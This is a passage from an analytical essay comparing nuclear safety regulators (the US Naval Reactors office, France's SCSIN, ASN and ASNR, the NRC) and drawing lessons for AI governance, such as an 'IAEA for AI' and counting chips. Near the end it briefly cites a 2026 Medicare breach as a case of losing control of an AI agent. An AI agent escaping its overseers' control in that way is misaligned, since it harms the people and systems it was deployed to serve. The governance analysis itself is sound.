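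In the inspection model's terms, the office has both knowledge and willingness. The engineers who set a technical requirement also help audit compliance with it. Several people report the same problem to the director separately, so a single manager would struggle to hide it. The office earns nothing by keeping a faulty reactor running, and a serious accident could close the foreign ports that now admit its ships. Rickover also insisted on having one person to blame, because he thought nobody was really responsible "unless you can point your finger at the person" when something goes wrong.

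Self-regulation alone does not explain Naval Reactors' results, because the Department of Energy also regulated its own nuclear weapons plants, and their record was much worse. In 1989 federal agents raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, where the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. GAO told Congress in 1991 that it had often testified about problems in the department and was pleased to discuss Naval Reactors as "a positive program", according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *GAO Testimony on ESH at NR Facilities*. Like Naval Reactors, the weapons plants were secret and outside the NRC's control, but they lacked its tight control of contractors.

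The Navy's system has weaknesses too. The Navy censured Rickover in 1985 for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from the shipbuilder General Dynamics. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors over exam cheating that had gone on at a nuclear training site for at least seven years before anyone reported it. GAO also thought secrecy had contributed to public mistrust. Outsiders cannot fully check the programme's record because much of the evidence is classified.

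The arrangement is also hard to extend to commercial work. When the Navy considered paying a private company to dismantle the carrier *Enterprise*, it was unclear which agency would regulate the job, and GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring Naval Reactors to settle the question with the NRC. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), US law has long let the energy and defence departments oversee reactors for government purposes, while the NRC licenses commercial ones. The NRC's new fast route for designs those departments have tested narrows that separation. Naval Reactors' record is weak support for this change, because the office stays responsible for its own reactors for decades, unlike a department that approves a startup's test reactor.

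### France's "small world"

France had even less separation between promoters and regulators. In 1973 the government created a nuclear safety service (SCSIN) inside the industry ministry, which also supervised the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF). The service got its technical advice from an institute inside the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state body that developed French reactors and bombs. *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2017) uses about 300 archive documents to reconstruct how this "small world" worked.

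EDF wrote a safety report for each stage of a plant's life. A standing group of experts then discussed it, and the group included representatives of EDF itself, the safety service, the CEA and the ministries. Many of the engineers had trained at the same schools and had worked together for years. They sometimes disagreed but tried to settle their differences in private, a style that foreigners called "French cooking".

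The group had few binding rules to apply. Until the mid-1970s the main legal text on nuclear safety was a 1963 decree. The safety service later published "basic safety rules", but these described good practice and their legal status was uncertain. By 1985 EDF had finished or started building 56 of the 58 reactors it was running in 2016, so France built its fleet almost entirely under this system.

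France's results were good but not perfect. Fuel partly melted in two older gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant and disabled some of its safety equipment. EDF and the authorities then reviewed flood defences at plants across the country. Japan's regulator had much the same position in government as France's, but Japanese officials knew of a similar danger at Fukushima and required no action. One possible reason for the difference is that French experts stayed in their field for decades, while Japanese officials kept changing posts. France has also never faced a tsunami like the one in 2011.

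### How France's regulator became independent

France separated its regulator slowly, and not in response to a major accident at home. Energethique, a site by retired CEA staff, attributes the change to growing demands for openness since the early 1980s. Those demands grew after Chernobyl in 1986, because many French people believed officials had played down the fallout. The safety service became a larger directorate in 1991. By the early 2000s it answered jointly to the ministers for industry, the environment and health, so no single ministry controlled it.

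A law of June 2006 then created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent authority. The president appointed three of its five commissioners and the heads of the two houses of parliament appointed one each, all for non-renewable six-year terms. The first chairman, André-Claude Lacoste, had led the previous body (World Nuclear News, *France's new safety authority begins work*) and now did much the same job with better legal protection.

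ASN used its powers against EDF. In 2017 it ordered the utility to shut all four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake might have breached a canal embankment and flooded the site. In 2019 it told EDF to repair eight faulty welds at the new Flamanville reactor before starting it, which added years to a project that was already very late. These decisions are stronger evidence of ASN's independence than the statute is. But they came after Fukushima, which might have made the old safety service stricter too.

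ASN relied on a separate technical institute, the IRSN, which published its own opinions, so the public could see when ASN departed from its experts' advice. President Emmanuel Macron's government wanted to merge the two bodies to make decisions faster as France prepared to build more reactors. The National Assembly rejected the plan in 2023, but parliament passed it in April 2024 and it became law on May 21. The merged authority, ASNR (2025), began work on January 1, 2025.

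A merger brings experts and decision-makers into closer contact, but the experts may hesitate to contradict colleagues who work for the same employer. According to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, Parliament asked for internal rules on where expert assessment ends and decision-making begins. Who oversees that boundary is a matter of public concern, and Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, asks whether the reform is a step back for democracy.

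The new authority also has to recruit from a small field. In December 2025 it set up an ethics committee, partly to advise on staff who move between the authority and the organisations it oversees. In its report for 2025, ASNR calls such moves "essential" because they spread technical knowledge and safety culture. The research on patent examiners suggests that many of these moves will need the committee's attention.

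### The case for one agency

Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped start the reactor company ThorCon, argues that the United States, France and Japan "had it right the first time". He says that anyone who controls a useful but dangerous technology has to balance safety against cost, and that a regulator whose only duty is safety cannot do this because it ignores the harm people suffer when a reactor stays closed. He recalls that when he asked Indonesian officials to compare the hazards of nuclear power and coal, one replied that he was a nuclear regulator and the problems of coal were not his concern.

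Suppose a further year of review would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths from reactor accidents, while the coal plant that runs in the meantime causes 20 deaths from air pollution. A regulator that counts only reactor accidents will order the review, although it leads to far more deaths than it prevents. Officials also have a personal reason to wait, since the public will blame them for an accident but not for deaths from coal smoke.

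Devanney is right about this bias, but a dual mandate is only one way to correct it. A legislature can tell a separate regulator to consider a technology's benefits without asking it to build or promote anything. An agency with its own programme has that programme to protect as well as the public's interest in cheap electricity. The AEC took money from safety research to develop its breeder reactor and hid the results of its cooling tests, and an honest weighing of benefits would not have required it to do either.

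Devanney praises Japan for building reactors quickly and cheaply before 2011, but the Fukushima accident that year led the country to shut all of them, and most are still closed. In *La sûreté nucléaire*, Lévêque concludes that the accident would probably have caused less damage without collusion between the authorities and the companies. Lévêque thinks nuclear power cannot progress without strong, independent and competent regulators. In the United States, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports a faster NRC but warns against weakening public confidence in the agency's independence, because support for new reactors partly depends on it.

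### Did separation make reactors unaffordable?

American reactors became far more expensive, but much of the increase came before Congress split the AEC. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Companies began building 48 of the American reactors between 1967 and 1972 and finished them before the Three Mile Island accident. Across this group, inflation-adjusted costs rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt to $1,800–$2,500. The AEC had approved construction of all 48. The American reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost $1,800–$11,000 per kilowatt.

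These figures leave out interest, so they understate what delays cost. Regulation may still be partly to blame, since the AEC was tightening its rules in the early 1970s and the NRC required many changes after 1979. But a regulator that still had a duty to promote nuclear power would also have had to respond to Three Mile Island.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation may also cause some soft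 costs, because workers have to wait and supervisors have to rewrite plans when it forces a late design change.

France's nuclear programme was cheaper than America's for reasons besides its friendly regulator. In 2015, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel compared French and American reactors and found that builders learned from earlier projects only when the same engineering firm had designed the reactor. EDF acted as its own engineer and ordered long series of similar plants, while dozens of American utilities bought different designs. Even so, France's national audit court found that the cost per megawatt roughly doubled between the Fessenheim plant of the late 1970s and the Chooz plant of 2000, before ASN existed.

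South Korea supports Devanney's argument better. Its construction costs fell over several decades, and until 2011 its regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear research. But in 2012 officials discovered that suppliers had been forging safety certificates for reactor parts for years. Costs may have been low partly because safety checks were not done.

### Other explanations for strong controls

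If an independent regulator is neither necessary nor enough, something else must explain why some controls work. One possible explanation is that some technologies require physical material that inspectors can measure. They can weigh plutonium and detect tiny traces of enriched uranium, but they have no comparable way to track ideas. The number of operators also matters, since a government can watch one utility or a few dozen clinics more easily than thousands of laboratories.

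Controls can weaken when a technology becomes commercially valuable. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report on four technologies, describes how this happened with encryption, the scrambling of messages to keep them secret. The US government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the limits, and in 1979 it began to win some support from academics by discussing them openly. Then banks and online shops began to need encryption, and American firms lost sales to foreign rivals that could sell stronger products. The National Academies published a critical report in 1996, and within a few years the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Weakened versions made for export left security holes that experts were still finding in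 2023.

Heritable editing has had the opposite conditions. Few couples need it, and people with very different politics object to it, so governments give up little by banning it. Such agreement can protect a weak institution, as it has protected the American budget clause on edited embryos.

Visible accidents can lead to strict rules quickly, though the pressure for them tends to fade. Rivalry between states has both hindered and helped controls. It defeated the Baruch Plan, but later gave the United States and the Soviet Union a common interest in safeguards.

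The table gives rough scores for the main cases. Each entry in the second column rates independence from industry, the programme and politicians, in that order.

| Case | Independence | Other conditions | Strength | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–75 | Medium, none, medium | Countable materials, few operators, rivalry with Moscow | Medium | Low |
| NRC, 1975–2024 | Medium, high, high | Countable materials, few operators, a visible accident | Medium | High |
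| Naval Reactors | High, none, high | One operator, no sales | High | High |
| France, 1973–2006 | Low, low, low | One utility, similar reactors | Medium | Medium |
| Japan's NISA, 2001–12 | Low, low, low | Few operators, high commercial value | Low | Low |
| IAEA safeguards | High, medium, low | Countable materials, rivals with a common interest | Medium | High |
| NIH rules on recombinant DNA | Low, none, medium | Few laboratories, low commercial value at first, threat of local bans | Medium | Low, as fears faded |
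| Britain's HFEA, on embryo editing | High, high, medium | Broad moral agreement, small market | High | High |
| US clause on edited embryos | No regulator involved | Broad moral agreement, small market | High | Medium |
| US encryption export rules | High, none, low | Software easy to copy, rising commercial value | Medium at first | Low |
| British and US AI testing institutes | Medium, low, low | Few developers, very high commercial value | Low | Low |

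We can't tell from the scores which condition matters most. Three kinds of independence and six other conditions, each present or absent, allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but the table has only 11 cases. The cases also overlap: the NRC inherited the AEC's staff, and the IAEA's safeguards depend on some of the same governments that run national programmes. Famous successes and failures are easier to find than ordinary regulators that little has been written about.

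Comparisons between closely matched cases are more useful. Naval Reactors and the weapons plants both regulated themselves inside one department, and France and Japan both kept their regulators inside an industry ministry. In each pair, one did much better, so expertise and internal discipline probably made a large difference. The AEC and the NRC oversaw many of the same reactors, and separation ended the regulator's duty to promote them. But Davis-Besse shows that officials can put a company's costs first without any such duty.

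### What carries over to AI

AI researchers have drawn heavily on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that did so, which cover the technology's early years, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz notes that the nuclear age happened only once, so we cannot observe what would have happened if governments had made other choices.

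The works on domestic rules generally favour one outside regulator with a clear mandate and deep technical knowledge, and some treat the NRC as a possible model. They make a stronger case for expertise than for independence. Naval Reactors has that expertise but no outside regulator, and the NRC has recently been losing experienced staff and political protection.

The best-known dispute is about an "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have supported. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that nuclear bombs need rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software with many ordinary uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot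 get elsewhere.

Supporters of the idea answer that advanced AI chips could serve the same role as uranium, because a handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate their production. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, one of the works Hatz reviewed, argues that inspectors could manage the task if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

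Counting chips could help inspectors find a very large training project, so an agency might use it to verify a promise not to train a certain kind of system. It would help much less once a model exists. A thief left with one of 100 stolen kilograms of plutonium has too little for a bomb, but one remaining copy of a dangerous model is still the whole model, and the agency could not take back copies that people had already downloaded.

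Vermeer says the choice of controls depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear-style controls would suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If the systems are dangerous but cheap, the history of encryption suggests that governments will struggle to contain the software. The same model may fit both descriptions at different times, because it can be very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy.

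Getting governments to agree on the danger is another obstacle. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach in 2026 made the risk of losing control of an AI agent more concrete, but it did far less to unite governments than Hiroshima did. Hatz reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

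The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research is also an imperfect precedent for AI. Vermeer attributes its success to a small group of scientists who shared values and faced a fairly narrow safety question. AI developers, including some who had signed it, largely ignored a similar call for a pause in 2023. But Vermeer gives too little credit to pressure from NIH, which controlled grants, and from towns that threatened to ban the research. AI companies do not depend on public grants, and they can move a project more easily than Harvard could move a laboratory.

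An AI company's internal safety team may resemble Naval Reactors in that it knows the product intimately and works for the organisation that builds it. But the Navy does not lose customers to a rival when it shuts down a reactor, and the director of Naval Reactors does not answer to investors. A government laboratory that built AI only for the state would be more like the Navy. However, outsiders would have to trust classified reports about software they had never seen, and a clean record would be even harder to interpret than the Navy's.
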